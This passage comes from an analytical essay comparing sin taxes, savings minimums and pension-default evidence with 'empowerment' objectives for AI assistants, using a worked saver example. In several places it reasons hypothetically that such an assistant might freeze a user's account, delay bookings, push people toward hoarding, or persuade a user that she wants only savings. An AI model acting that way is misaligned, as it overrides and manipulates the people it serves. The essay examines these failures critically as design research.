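The figure for the push that never stops depends heavily on there being only three periods, because the last one is a third of Ruth's life. With 40 periods, the right influence starts at 0.29 and is still 0.27 with ten periods left. A constant push of 0.30 would lead her to spend the same amount every period and leave about 1% of her money unspent at the end, whereas her bias alone would cost her about 6%. So a push that never stops can serve a biased person fairly well over a long life if it is the right size for her. The same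 push would cost someone with no bias about 6.6%, so about 57% of users would have to be like Ruth before it helped on average.

The right push also depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value to Ruth. If her satisfaction levelled off faster than a logarithm, a lean last period would hurt more, and a naive Ruth would save more of her own accord. If her coefficient of relative risk aversion were 2, a value economists often test, instead of the logarithm's 1, the right influence at the start would fall from 0.20 to 0.11. With a coefficient of 0.5, it would rise to 0.34. A designer would need to know this coefficient as well as her β.

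All these figures assume that she doesn't try to offset the assistant's push. If she noticed that she always ended up with 80% of what she asked for, she could ask for 46.9 units and get her 37.5. Real savers can also undo a push toward saving, for example by opting out or withdrawing the money later.

### One push for people who differ

The problem of pushing everyone equally also arises with taxes on unhealthy food. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, studied goods such as potato chips, which give pleasure now and harm health later. Suppose a bag costs 1 dollar and does 2 dollars' worth of harm. A person should buy it only if the pleasure is worth more than 3 dollars to her. With a β of 0.9, she counts the later harm as only 1.80 dollars, so she buys the bag whenever the pleasure is worth more than 2.80 dollars.

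A tax of 10 cents changes an unbiased shopper's behaviour only if the bag is worth between 3.00 and 3.10 to her. In that case she goes without it and loses at most 10 cents. The tax also raises the biased shopper's threshold for buying from 2.70 to 2.79. If the bag is worth between those amounts to her, the tax prevents a purchase that would have left her 21 to 30 cents worse off. A smaller tax would shrink the unbiased shopper's loss toward zero, but the biased shoppers it stopped would still gain close to 30 cents each. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that if everyone's welfare counts equally, some tax is better than none, however few people are biased. The same reasoning explains why a weak push did so well in Ruth's example.

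They also work out how large the tax should be. If a share φ of shoppers have a given β, the rest have no bias, and the pleasure people get from chips is spread evenly over a range, the best tax is

t = (c + p) × φβ(1 − β) / (1 − φ + φβ²)

where p is the price and c the later harm. With harm worth twice the price, the best tax is 14.9% of the price if half of shoppers have a β of 0.9, and 5.6% if a fifth of them do. The tax can be large even when the bias is small, because it has to make up for a health cost that is bigger than the price. These are illustrations, and O'Donoghue and Rabin did not estimate any of the inputs.

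*The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, the best uniform tax is higher than the average distortion that self-control problems cause. Ruth's example is similar. If everyone had a β of 0.7, the best constant push that stopped in time would be about 0.17. If only half did, it would be 0.10, a little more than half as much.

The government can hand back the proceeds of a tax on chips. Unbiased people buy fewer chips than biased people, so they pay less tax than they get back, and O'Donoghue and Rabin find that both groups can end up better off on average. An assistant that talks an unbiased person out of a holiday collects nothing that could compensate her.

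The other is the assumption that nobody has a β above 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that some people may, but set them aside because present bias seems more common. But Miriam already spends too little, so even the slightest push makes her worse off, and her loss from a small push is not negligible, whereas an unbiased person's is. If half the assistant's users had a β of 0.9 and half had 1.1, the best push in the three-period example would be only about 0.006. The argument that a small push is nearly harmless therefore holds only if people like Miriam are clearly outnumbered.

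O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose a way to treat people differently without knowing who is biased. The government would set a high tax on chips and sell a licence, for as little as a cent, that exempts the holder from future tax. Because people buy the licence ahead of time, they follow their long-run preferences and buy it only if they want to eat chips later. In the simplest case, where people know exactly what their future tastes will be, everyone then does what they had planned, including naive people who see no need for protection.

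An assistant could do something similar by asking Ruth in January which trips she wants to take that year and dropping its objections to those. But this would not cover trips she could not have foreseen, such as a flight to see a dying friend. O'Donoghue and Rabin face the same problem with shoppers who arrive without a licence, and they find that the tax should be lower when there are more such shoppers.

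### A floor instead of a steady pull

A tax on chips affects every purchase, and so does the assistant's push. Another approach is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave other choices alone. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which choices a person should leave open if she expects to be tempted later. If temptation were the only concern, she should fix her spending in advance. But she also expects to learn things she can't know yet, such as whether the boiler will break. She will want some room to respond to these, and only she will know how pressing the need is.

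Their main result is that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a further condition on how needs vary, which many standard distributions meet, the minimum is the only rule needed, and the saver can do as she likes with the rest of her money.

Suppose Ruth has 60 units to spend over two periods and a β of 0.7. Her need for money in the first period, θ, multiplies the satisfaction she gets from spending then, and is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Without bias she would spend 60 × θ / (θ + 1) in the first period, which is 30 when θ is 1. With her bias she spends 60 × θ / (θ + 0.7), or 35.3 when θ is 1. An unbiased person with a θ of 1.43 would also spend 35.3, so nobody can tell from the spending alone whether Ruth is giving in to temptation or has a real need.

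But if her θ is 1.3, she wants to spend 39. An unbiased person would spend at most 36, the right amount for the greatest possible need, so a rule that forbids spending more than 36 does her no harm by her own long-run standard.

The best limit is tighter than that. Amador and colleagues show that it should be set at the spending that suits the average need of the people it holds back. With these numbers, that means spending no more than 32.1 and saving at least 27.9. If Ruth's β were 0.9, the minimum saving would fall to 25.4. At 0.5 it would rise to 30, and she would have no real choice, because she would always want to spend at least the remaining 30. An account locked until the second period is enough to enforce the rule.

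Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the results in their 2013 *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*. They showed that the best arrangement sometimes includes burning money, which means deliberately wasting some of it to discourage extra spending. A savings minimum on its own is therefore optimal in fewer cases than the original proofs implied. It is still enough in Ruth's case, where every level of need is equally likely.

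With a minimum, the assistant stops pushing Ruth to save once she has put away 27.9 units, and it has no reason to object if she spends the rest on her holiday. The pull toward accumulation has no such stopping point. Amador and colleagues suggest that their results may also apply to minimum-schooling laws, which likewise set a lower limit and let people study beyond it. But setting the savings minimum requires knowing β and the range of needs, and an empowerment objective includes neither.

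### When nobody knows who is biased

Amador and colleagues' basic model gives everyone the same β. In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023) let β vary between households. In their model, a government divides each household's money among accounts with different penalties for withdrawing it before retirement, and shares out the penalties it collects. The government knows how β and urgent needs vary across the population, but not any one household's β or needs. The households are naive about their bias.

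If everyone had the same β, a single account with a withdrawal penalty of about 1 − β, or roughly 30% for a β of 0.7, would do almost as well as any arrangement could. The assistant's influence in Ruth's example is about the same size when she has many periods left, because (T − 1) / T is then close to 1.

The result changes when β is spread evenly across households between 0.2 and 1. A large withdrawal may then come from a household with a broken boiler or from one with a strong bias, and no single penalty suits both. The best single account raises welfare as much as giving everyone 3.6% more resources would. The upper limit for any arrangement is about 6.1%. Two accounts, one freely available and one locked until retirement, get within 0.04 percentage points of that limit.

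The gains are very uneven. Households with a β of 0.2 gain the equivalent of about 30% of their wealth from the locked account. Those with a β of 0.82 break even, and those with no bias lose 0.23%. (The break-even point is about 0.82 in Ruth's example too, but the models are so different that this is a coincidence.)

That 0.23% is about a tenth of what an unbiased person lost from the push of 0.20 in the three-period example. The locked account holds roughly what an unbiased household would have saved anyway, so it restricts the household only when it has an unusually pressing need. The steady push reduces an unbiased person's spending in every period until it stops. This is a strong reason to prefer strict limits on part of a person's money to mild pressure on all of it.

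Mild penalties achieve little in this model. When Beshears and colleagues add a third account with a moderate penalty, the best penalty is 13%, close to the 10% that Americans pay on early withdrawals from many retirement accounts. Households still take out 90% of the money before retirement, and the account adds only 0.03% to the gain. This is largely because the locked account already provides for retirement, so households have little need to leave money in the third.

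The value of these measures depends on how biased people are. The average β in the model is 0.6, which is nearer to the estimate from household finances than to most experimental averages. If everyone had a β of 0.9, the best single penalty would be worth less than 0.1% of their resources, and the pair of open and locked accounts about 0.015%. The case for locking money away therefore depends on people with a β well below the experimental average. The model also has only two periods, no differences in income, and no link between strong bias and urgent need. Beshears and colleagues say that much more work is needed to test whether the results hold under more realistic assumptions.

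The government in these models cannot see people's needs, but an assistant could see some of them. As Amador and colleagues point out, if an outsider could verify a person's needs, that person could commit in advance to how much to spend in each case, and temptation would no longer matter. An assistant with access to Ruth's messages and bills would know that her boiler had failed. It could release the money for the repair and keep the rest locked, but it could not tell from an invoice whether a flight to Lisbon should count as a need.

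## Whether an empowerment objective can be made to value spending

A good push toward saving weakens as Ruth has less time left, and a good savings minimum stops applying once she has met it. An empowerment objective's push toward saving does neither, so critics expect it to lead to hoarding. Its defenders have suggested several changes that might give the assistant a reason to let her spend.

### Matching the person's discount rate

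When Steven Byrnes raised the hoarding problem in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell replied that one could tune the assistant's discount rate to match the person's. The assistant would then favor trading some of her long-term options for short-term ones. He warned against adjusting the rate too far, because options stand in for a person's goals only when the discount factor is close to 1.

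But a discount rate only compares options at one date with options at another, and Ruth's holiday does not count as an option at any date. Suppose the assistant adds up her bits over the coming years, multiplying by a factor γ for each year of delay. If she buys something and uses it up, she has fewer tokens in later years and no more in any year, so the total falls. A smaller γ shrinks the loss, but only a γ of 0 removes it, and then the assistant is indifferent between her spending and saving.

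In the ten-year shop example, skipping the first purchase gave Ruth 2.17 more bits in each of the nine later years. The table shows how much the assistant values that gain today.

| Discount factor γ | Gain from skipping the purchase, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 |
| 0.95 | 15.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |

A lower yearly discount factor γ does change the advice about investments. Suppose a course lowers Ruth's empowerment by 1 bit a year for three years, then raises it by 1 bit a year for the next forty. The assistant recommends the course only if γ is above about 0.79. When the day to choose arrives, Ruth gives next year 0.665 times the weight of today, and an assistant that used 0.665 as its γ would tell her to skip the course as well as the holiday.

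Copying her β and δ separately is no better. A shorter course might reduce her empowerment by 2 bits in one year and raise it by 2.5 the next. With a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95, the assistant would weigh a loss of 1.33 against a gain of 1.58 a year ahead and recommend the course. When the course was about to start, it would weigh 2 against 1.66 and advise her to drop it, just when she was tempted to do so herself. A designer could correct her present bias by copying δ and leaving out β, but the two are hard to separate from her behaviour, and the assistant would still never favour the holiday.

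### Stopping the count at a date

Cannell claims only that, beyond some reasonable cut-off, empowerment approximates what people want. Stephen Zhao answered that any fixed cut-off creates odd cases near it.

Suppose the assistant counts Ruth's options only up to the end of 2060, when she is about to retire. It would still object to a holiday in 2059, but in 2061 it would not object if she gave away all her savings, because it ignores the thirty years she has to live on them. In 2059 it would also advise her against an annuity that paid her an income for life, since nearly all the payments would come after 2060.

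A window that always covers the next ten years has no such edge, but it would lead the assistant to advise Ruth against a pension too. Money she paid in at thirty would be locked until sixty, beyond the end of the window. The assistant would have her keep the money in a current account, and it would object to her spending it as firmly at eighty as at thirty.

Zhao thought the cut-off might have to change over time and did not expect that to be easy. One option is to base it on life expectancy, which Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention as a possible guide to how much a person's later power should count. If Ruth can expect N more years, the matching discount factor is about 1 − 1/N. Carrying one spare token, at 2.17 bits a year, is then worth about 106 bits to the assistant when she has fifty years left, 19.5 when she has ten and 2.17 when she has two. This is the best of the horizon adjustments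 because the assistant's incentive against spending weakens as she ages, as it should, but it never becomes an incentive to spend.

### Learned wants for the near future, options for the rest

Cannell's preferred remedy, adding a learned model of Ruth's short-term wants to the long-term empowerment objective, would stop the hoarding. But someone has to decide how many units of enjoyment one bit of empowerment is worth.

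In the shop with eight items, the assistant recommends that Ruth make her first purchase in year 16 if enjoying an item counts for half a bit, in year 7 if it counts for 1 bit, and in year 1 if it counts for more than 2.17 bits. The timing also depends on how many items the shop sells: if it doubles its stock to sixteen items and enjoyment still counts for 1 bit, Ruth waits until year 15, even if she has no interest in the new items.

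Suppose saving the holiday money would add 2 bits to Ruth's options. The holiday is worth 100 units, so the assistant recommends saving if a bit is worth more than 50. By the long-run criterion, the savings are worth 123.5, or about 62 units a bit, so it recommends saving. If the assistant instead infers the value of a bit from what Ruth does on the day, when she values the savings at 86.5, it gets about 43 and recommends the holiday.

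So the correction comes from learning from Ruth's plans and ignoring her choices on the day, which the assistant could do without an empowerment term. The term is still useful because one price per bit is easier to estimate than thirty years of future tastes. A designer might base the price on what typical savers do, but that would bring back the problem of giving the same push to people who differ.

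Zhao considered another combination, in which the assistant normally raises the person's empowerment but switches to helping her reach her goal when it detects that she means to commit to something. He thought it had other problems. For saving, it would also switch at the wrong time, because a present-biased person is most set on the holiday when she books it.

### A measure built from goals

Heitzig and Potham go further than Cannell and rebuild the measure from scratch. Their assistant models how Ruth would behave given each goal she might have, and uses that model to calculate her long-term power in steps.

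1. For each possible goal, it estimates the chance that she attains it, reduced by a factor γ_h for each step of delay. A goal she has already attained counts as 1.
2. It squares these numbers, so that reliable goals count for more, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. The result is her power at that moment, P, in bits.
3. If there are several people, it combines their power in a way that gives most weight to those who have least.
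4. It combines the moments into long-term power, L. For one person whose future is certain, and with the simplest settings, this is

L = −log₂(P-penalties added up) = −log₂ Σ γ_rᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ)

The assistant is then more likely to pick actions that raise L. It does not always pick the best one, because the measure may have missed something.

The factor γ_r, between 0 and 1, sets how much later power counts relative to power now. The parameter η sets how strongly the objective penalizes uneven power over time. Each term in the sum is a penalty that shrinks quickly as Ruth's power grows, so the moments when she has least power dominate the total.

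This makes η the closest match to the life-cycle model in any of these proposals. Suppose Ruth has 10 bits in her working years and 3 bits in retirement, with η at 1 and γ_r close to 1. A purchase that removes 1 bit from her working years lowers L by about 0.01, while one that removes 1 bit from her retirement lowers it by 0.99. In a small grid-world test in 2025, Heitzig and Potham set the parameter for how strictly the assistant maximizes to 5. At that setting, an assistant choosing between allowing and discouraging the purchase would discourage the first kind 51% of the time and the second 97%.

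The assistant would still have no reason to recommend the holiday. One axiom, "momentism", makes long-term power depend only on how much power people have at each moment. Another makes long-term power rise whenever power at any moment rises. Together they imply that, for every allowed value of γ_r and η, a purchase lowers the score if it reduces Ruth's power at some later moment and never increases it. The score does not depend on what she does with her power or whether she ever uses it.

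Counting an attained goal as 1 adds little reward for spending, because with γ_h at 0.99, a goal she could attain tomorrow already counts as 0.99. Suppose she has one token and nine possible goals: to keep the token, or to own any one of the eight items. Her power is log₂(1 + 8 × 0.99²), or 3.14 bits. (The 1 is for keeping the token, a goal she has already attained. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal.) After she buys something, she has attained one goal and can reach no others, so her power is log₂(1) = 0.

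### Asking for confirmation, then obeying

Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant would ask for confirmation and then obey, although these zeros suggest that it would refuse to buy anything. Asking again has some value because a command may be a slip, and an irreversible action ends the person's ability to change her mind. But if the assistant never obeyed, Ruth could not attain the goal, so she would not have had the power in the first place.

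In the paper's example, a person wants either A or B and asks for the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant commits in advance to acting after a fixed number of matching orders, and starts over if an order doesn't match. With γ_h at 0.99, the paper's formula gives these results.

| Orders needed | Chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

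Two is best, so the assistant asks back once. Heitzig and Potham (2025) had it ask back twice for the same figures. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure is calculated as if she never makes mistakes.

Asking Ruth to confirm her choice about the holiday protects against random slips, which is how the model treats mistakes, but present bias pushes her the same way each time the assistant asks. In the earlier example with random errors, Ruth chose on the day to save 76% of the time if she was unbiased and 34% if she was present-biased. If the assistant waits for two matching answers in a row, those figures become 91% and 21%, because confirmation makes her more likely to get whatever she leans toward at the moment. To help a present-biased Ruth, the assistant would have to ask at least one of the questions while the holiday was still some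 way off.

The assistant's commitment matters too, because once Ruth has confirmed the booking, the power she had beforehand has already counted. Money still in the account scores higher than money spent, so an assistant free to reconsider could gain by delaying the booking for a day, as long as it expected to book eventually. It could make the same calculation the next day, just as naive Ruth kept putting off her pension form and never filled it in. Heitzig and Potham's assistant avoids this because it binds itself before she gives the order.

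Their example also sets γ_r at 0, so the assistant considers only her power at the moment it makes the commitment. In the 2025 paper, the number of times it asks rises with γ_r. An assistant with γ_r high enough to give weight to Ruth's pension would therefore question her purchases more often than this one does.

### Weighting goals by what the person seems to want

All these results depend on another axiom, that every possible goal counts equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of a person's goals, forms beliefs about them as it watches her, and weights each goal by how likely she is to have it.

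This is the only adjustment to the measure itself that can make it favour spending. Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth wants one particular item and divides the remaining probability equally among the other eight goals. The goal of having that item counts in full if she buys it and slightly less if she waits, but waiting keeps the other goals within reach. The table shows how sure the assistant must be before buying scores higher than waiting.

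| γ_h | Certainty needed to favour buying |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 52% |

A patient assistant needs to be almost certain, because it counts a day's delay as a small loss. The calculation also assumes that an attained goal stays attained. That is true of owning a laptop, but a week in Portugal ends, so the designer would have to define the goal as having been to Portugal.

Whether the assistant corrects present bias depends on how quickly it revises its beliefs about what the user wants. Ruth has said for a year that she would rather save, but today she says she would rather go away. An assistant that revises its beliefs quickly will book the trip, while one that revises them slowly will keep to the savings plan. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting this rate to move between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. For a saver, a slow rate serves the same purpose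 as the long-run criterion. But a slow learner would also be slow to accept a real change of mind, such as the wish to fly to Lisbon when a friend falls ill.

Heitzig and Potham also mention treating long-term power as a limit. The assistant would help people with whatever they asked, provided that long-term human power did not fall. Applied to one saver, this limit gives saving a stopping point, which the plain objective lacks, because Ruth could spend whatever she didn't need to keep her power steady. But someone who had never saved could go on saving nothing. And at seventy-five, when Ruth ought to be drawing on her savings, the limit would stop the assistant from helping her do so. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy, as it would be in old age.

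### Blocking a purchase or advising against it

An assistant can stop Ruth's purchase by freezing her account or by talking her out of it. Freezing the account removes an option, so an objective that counts options discourages it, but only a little. In the ten-year example, freezing her account for the first year lowers the objective by 3 bits, while skipping that year's purchase raises it by 19.5. So if persuasion failed, the assistant would still score higher by freezing the account.

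Here a lower discount factor γ helps somewhat. The freeze removes options immediately and its benefit comes later, so it no longer raises the objective when γ is below about 0.58 a year. Advising against the purchase removes no options, so it raises the objective at any γ above 0.

Heitzig and Potham's measure penalizes a general policy of blocking much more heavily, because power in their sense depends on what the assistant will let Ruth do. If it refused every purchase, her power would be 0 bits even while she held the token. If it bought whatever she asked for the next day, her power would be 3.14 bits until she spent the token. If every purchase took thirty days longer to go through, she would still have 2.40 bits, and she would keep them for a month longer before they fell to zero. The measure therefore discourages outright refusal but still allows long waiting periods.

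They also consider a person who might harm herself with something the assistant could provide. The assistant would weigh the power she would gain now against the power she could lose later, and would provide it only if it thought harm very unlikely. A credit card fits that description. An assistant that expected Ruth to run up debts would have good reason not to arrange one for her, and declining would be neither a block nor advice.

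Their original, goal-agnostic assistant has one advantage when it comes to advice. In the 2025 version, it assumes that a person's goals may change at any time and draws them afresh, all equally likely, at each step of its calculation. Persuading Ruth that she doesn't care for travel would therefore gain it nothing, because it would expect her to be as likely as before to want a trip tomorrow. (It might still mislead people about one another. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it could do so where false beliefs help people reach their goals.)

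Weighting goals by learned beliefs about what Ruth wants removes this protection, because the assistant's score would then rise if she came to want things she already had. The easiest way to raise the score might be to persuade her that she wants only money in the account.

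## What happened when people were pushed to save or to study

Nobody has measured whether an AI could persuade someone like Ruth to want only money in her account. But employers, banks and universities have pushed people to save and study for decades, and economists have tracked the results. People often resisted, which limited both the good these efforts did and the harm they could do.

### Early results on workplace pensions

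Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that takes a share of each pay cheque, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Traditionally, employees had to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a default contribution rate, and they can change the rate or opt out.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, cite a 2001 survey that shows why pushing people to save looked promising. At one large employer, 68% of staff felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

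*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large company that had begun automatically enrolling new staff in its retirement plan at 3% of pay. Among people in their first 3 to 15 months, 86% participated, compared with 37% under the old system. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

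A randomized trial later supported part of that explanation. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% employer match did. They concluded that automatic enrolment worked largely because of present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans.

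Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a second policy, automatic escalation, and reported on it in 2004. At a manufacturing company, a consultant advised employees to save more straight away. He offered those who refused a plan that would raise their contribution rate with each pay rise, so that their take-home pay would never fall. Of these employees, 78% joined, and 80% of participants were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. The plan suits present-biased people because agreeing to it takes nothing from them today. But participants chose to join, so some might have raised their saving anyway.

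Madrian and Shea had already warned that automatic enrolment might lower total 401(k) saving after only a few years. People who would have signed up at 6% can stay at the default rate of 3%. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) reprints their warning.

### Why most of the gain disappeared

More than twenty years later, several economists who had helped produce the early results checked how much of the gain lasted. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine US companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

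For each person, they worked out how much would remain in the retirement system when she left the company, assuming a 5% return. They then converted that sum into the steady contribution rate that would have produced it. The table gives the average gain at the four companies that introduced only automatic enrolment.

| What the estimate includes | Gain in saving rate, in percentage points of income |
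|---|---|
| First year of service, projected forward | 2.2 |
| First five years of service | 1.8 |
| Matching money that people forfeit by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals by people who leave | 0.6 |

The gain shrank over five years because most people who had to sign up for themselves eventually did, and then raised their contributions faster than automatically enrolled staff. At the company with the highest default of the four, 5% of pay, the final estimate was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Staff there already saved a good deal, and the default seems to have kept some of them from saving more.

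Americans change jobs often, and many employers let people keep matching contributions only after several years' service, so people who leave sooner can forfeit them. Withdrawals caused the largest loss. Employees who leave can take their money in cash, usually with a 10% tax penalty if they are under 59½, and on average they withdrew 42% of balances. Employers could close accounts holding less than 1,000 dollars and send a cheque, so almost all the money in those accounts was cashed out. Even people with 10,000 to 20,000 dollars took out about 35%.

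Present bias may explain both the early gain and the later loss, according to a 2022 model by three of these economists, Beshears, Choi and Laibson, with Peter Maxted. Opting out is a chore, so a present-biased employee puts it off and keeps saving. When she changes jobs, she can withdraw the money more easily, and the same bias may lead her to do so.

Suppose Ruth leaves a job with 3,000 dollars in her account. She can take 2,700 today, after the penalty, or leave the money to grow to 3,150 in a year. (The example ignores income tax and treats every dollar as equally satisfying.) With her β of 0.7 and δ of 0.95, she values next year's 3,150 at about 2,095, so she takes the cash. Without present bias, she would value it at about 2,990 and leave the money in the account. Here, the 10% penalty deters only people whose β is above about 0.90.

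Withdrawals are not always mistakes. In their overview, Beshears and colleagues point out that someone between jobs may need the cash badly.

The apparent effect of automatic escalation shrank even more. Where employers already enrolled staff automatically, escalation raised saving by 0.2% of income, or 0.3% in the August 2024 version of the paper. Where employers introduced both policies together, saving rose by 0.8% of income. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their saving rates at a similar pace anyway.

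On a salary of $40,000, a gain of 2.2% is $880 a year, which would grow to about $106,000 over forty years at a 5% return. A gain of 0.6% is $240 a year, which would grow to about $29,000.

Nine companies is a small sample, and the method assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. Vanguard, a large plan administrator, reports that about 60% of employees accept escalation. When Choi and colleagues applied that rate, the gain rose to 0.9% of income for escalation alone and 1.1% for both policies together. In *The Edlin factor strikes again*, a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the remaining effect "still impressive", while his correspondent thought that missing by a factor of four was serious. Gelman has a point, since the policy costs little relative to what it adds. But 0.6% of income is not enough for a household that has saved almost nothing.

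### Saving less in the next job

People can also undo a default by saving less later. Choukhmane (2025) found this in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, using data from more than 100 US plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment raised contributions strongly after 12 months, but the average gain was modest after 36. It still made savings more equal, because people who would otherwise have saved the least gained the most.

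An earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019), followed British workers as they changed jobs. The government required large employers to enrol staff automatically before it required small ones to, so some people moved from a company with automatic enrolment to one without it. They were about 12 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan than colleagues who came from companies the rule did not yet cover, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. The 12-point estimate is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 points, but it is not evidence that a few years of enrolment create a saving habit. The effect did not appear when the new employer also enrolled people automatically.

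Choukhmane's 2019 model of lifetime saving explains employees' inertia by a fairly small cost, equivalent to about $250 each time they change their contribution rate. In the model, automatic enrolment adds almost nothing to most people's wealth at retirement, but it does help people with the lowest lifetime earnings.

Whether the policy is worth having then depends on whose patience is used to judge it. In the model, leaving people to sign up for themselves is best if the policymaker discounts the future exactly as workers do and does not favour the poor. If the policymaker is more patient than workers, the best policy is a default near the contribution rate at which the employer stops matching. Judging pension policy therefore involves the same dispute over standards as judging Ruth's holiday.

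Compulsory saving is harder to undo. In a 2014 paper on pensions, Raj Chetty and four colleagues used records covering the Danish population. They classed about 85% of people as passive savers, who hardly adjusted their other saving when an employer or the government put more into their pensions. The other 15% or so responded actively to tax subsidies, but mainly by moving money between accounts. Overall, people offset about 30% of the extra compulsory saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more.

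### Whether people borrow to save

A person who saves more must spend less, earn more or borrow, and a pension statement does not show which. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) linked pension and credit records for civilians the US Army hired before and after it introduced automatic enrolment. Four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised cumulative contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary, with little sign of financial distress. The sample was too small to rule out a substantial rise in debt.

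A much larger test took place in Britain, where regulators used the last two digits of each firm's payroll tax number to set the date by which it had to start enrolling staff in a pension. This made the order effectively random across about 160,000 small employers. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) compared the credit files of about 650,000 employees who had joined earlier or later as a result.

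Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension and £7 to her unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. The new debt was about a fifth of the new pension saving, but about half of what the employee contributed herself, because the rest of the saving came from her employer and tax relief. The rise in debt was concentrated among younger people and those with good credit scores, who could borrow more easily.

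Enrolment seems to have left most of these people no worse off. Over 41 months, the share who had defaulted on a loan in the previous six years fell by 1.6 percentage points, and credit scores rose slightly. The share with a mortgage rose by 1.9 points from a base of 38%. A mortgage comes with a house as well as a debt, so the effect on net wealth is unclear. Some people may have borrowed because they did not notice their pay had fallen. Others may have sensibly spent part of the employer's contribution in advance, and the data do not distinguish the two groups.

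Larger contributions may lead to more borrowing. Britain later raised the minimum total contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of qualifying earnings. Opt-outs did not rise significantly, partly because anyone who left would lose a growing employer contribution. But Choukhmane and Christopher Palmer found in 2023 that for each pound these increases took from their pay, customers of one bank spent about 34p less and owed about 79p more on its credit cards. This estimate of added card debt is far higher than the one from the small firms, where card debt did not rise significantly.

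An assistant that could see Ruth's pension but not her credit card would therefore overestimate how much it had helped her. If it could see both, it would have a reason to object to the borrowing, since interest reduces her later options. Without borrowing, she would have to fund the extra saving by spending less.

### A default that was too high

A British company enrolled new staff at 12% of pay, well above the usual 3% to 6%. It matched only contributions between 12% and 18%, so an employee could usually do better by saving less than 12% in some years and more in others than by contributing 12% every year.

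Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, found that 25% of staff were still contributing at the default rate after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Since 66% of staff kept the default investments, those who changed their rate were not unusually keen on managing money. They seem to have had some idea of how much they wanted to save and acted on it.

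The employees who stayed at the 12% default earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted. One possible explanation was that 12% suited them better, but low earners who opted out tended to choose rates further from 12% than high earners did. The researchers concluded that low-paid staff face greater obstacles to making an active choice, such as procrastination or unfamiliarity with pensions. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

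The result is evidence against a strong, uniform push to save. Low-paid staff, who often have good reasons to save little, were the slowest to leave a default savings rate that was too high, and an empowerment-maximizing assistant would push them hardest.

### Locked accounts

Savers have to opt in to commitment devices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran the best-known trial with a rural bank in the Philippines and published it in 2006. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen current and former customers an account that stayed locked until a date or savings goal they picked. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was the only reason to choose it.

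About 28% of the people offered an account opened one. A year later, the bank balances of everyone who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than a control group's. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to accept. But only about half the people who opened an account put any money in after the first deposit. After two and a half years, the gap between the groups had more than halved and was no longer statistically significant.

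The researchers also found that women who had received the offer gained more say in household decisions, especially those who had started with little. A good measure of empowerment ought to count this gain, even though the account took away one of their choices at the bank.

A badly chosen commitment can leave people worse off. Anett John tested a stricter account in the Philippines, in which customers promised regular deposits and set their own penalty for missing them. She reported in 2020 that 55% broke the contract and paid the penalty. The evidence suggested that many had underestimated their self-control problem and chosen a penalty too small to keep them saving.

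A push toward saving could have helped some of these people keep up their deposits. But most customers in the first trial did not want a locked account, and the researchers could not tell how many had no present bias and how many had it without noticing.

### Deadlines

In a 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested deadlines with professionals taking a course at MIT. One class had three papers due at evenly spaced times. The other class set its own binding deadlines, with a penalty for lateness, and could have chosen the last day for all three. Only about a quarter did so, which suggests that most of the class expected to procrastinate. The class with fixed deadlines got slightly higher marks, about 89 against 86, but students were not randomly assigned to the two classes.

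In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 people to find errors in three dull texts over three weeks. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, people who set their own found fewer, and people with a single final deadline found the fewest. Those with evenly spaced deadlines also enjoyed the texts least. An assistant that counted only skills or earnings would register the better work but not the lost enjoyment.

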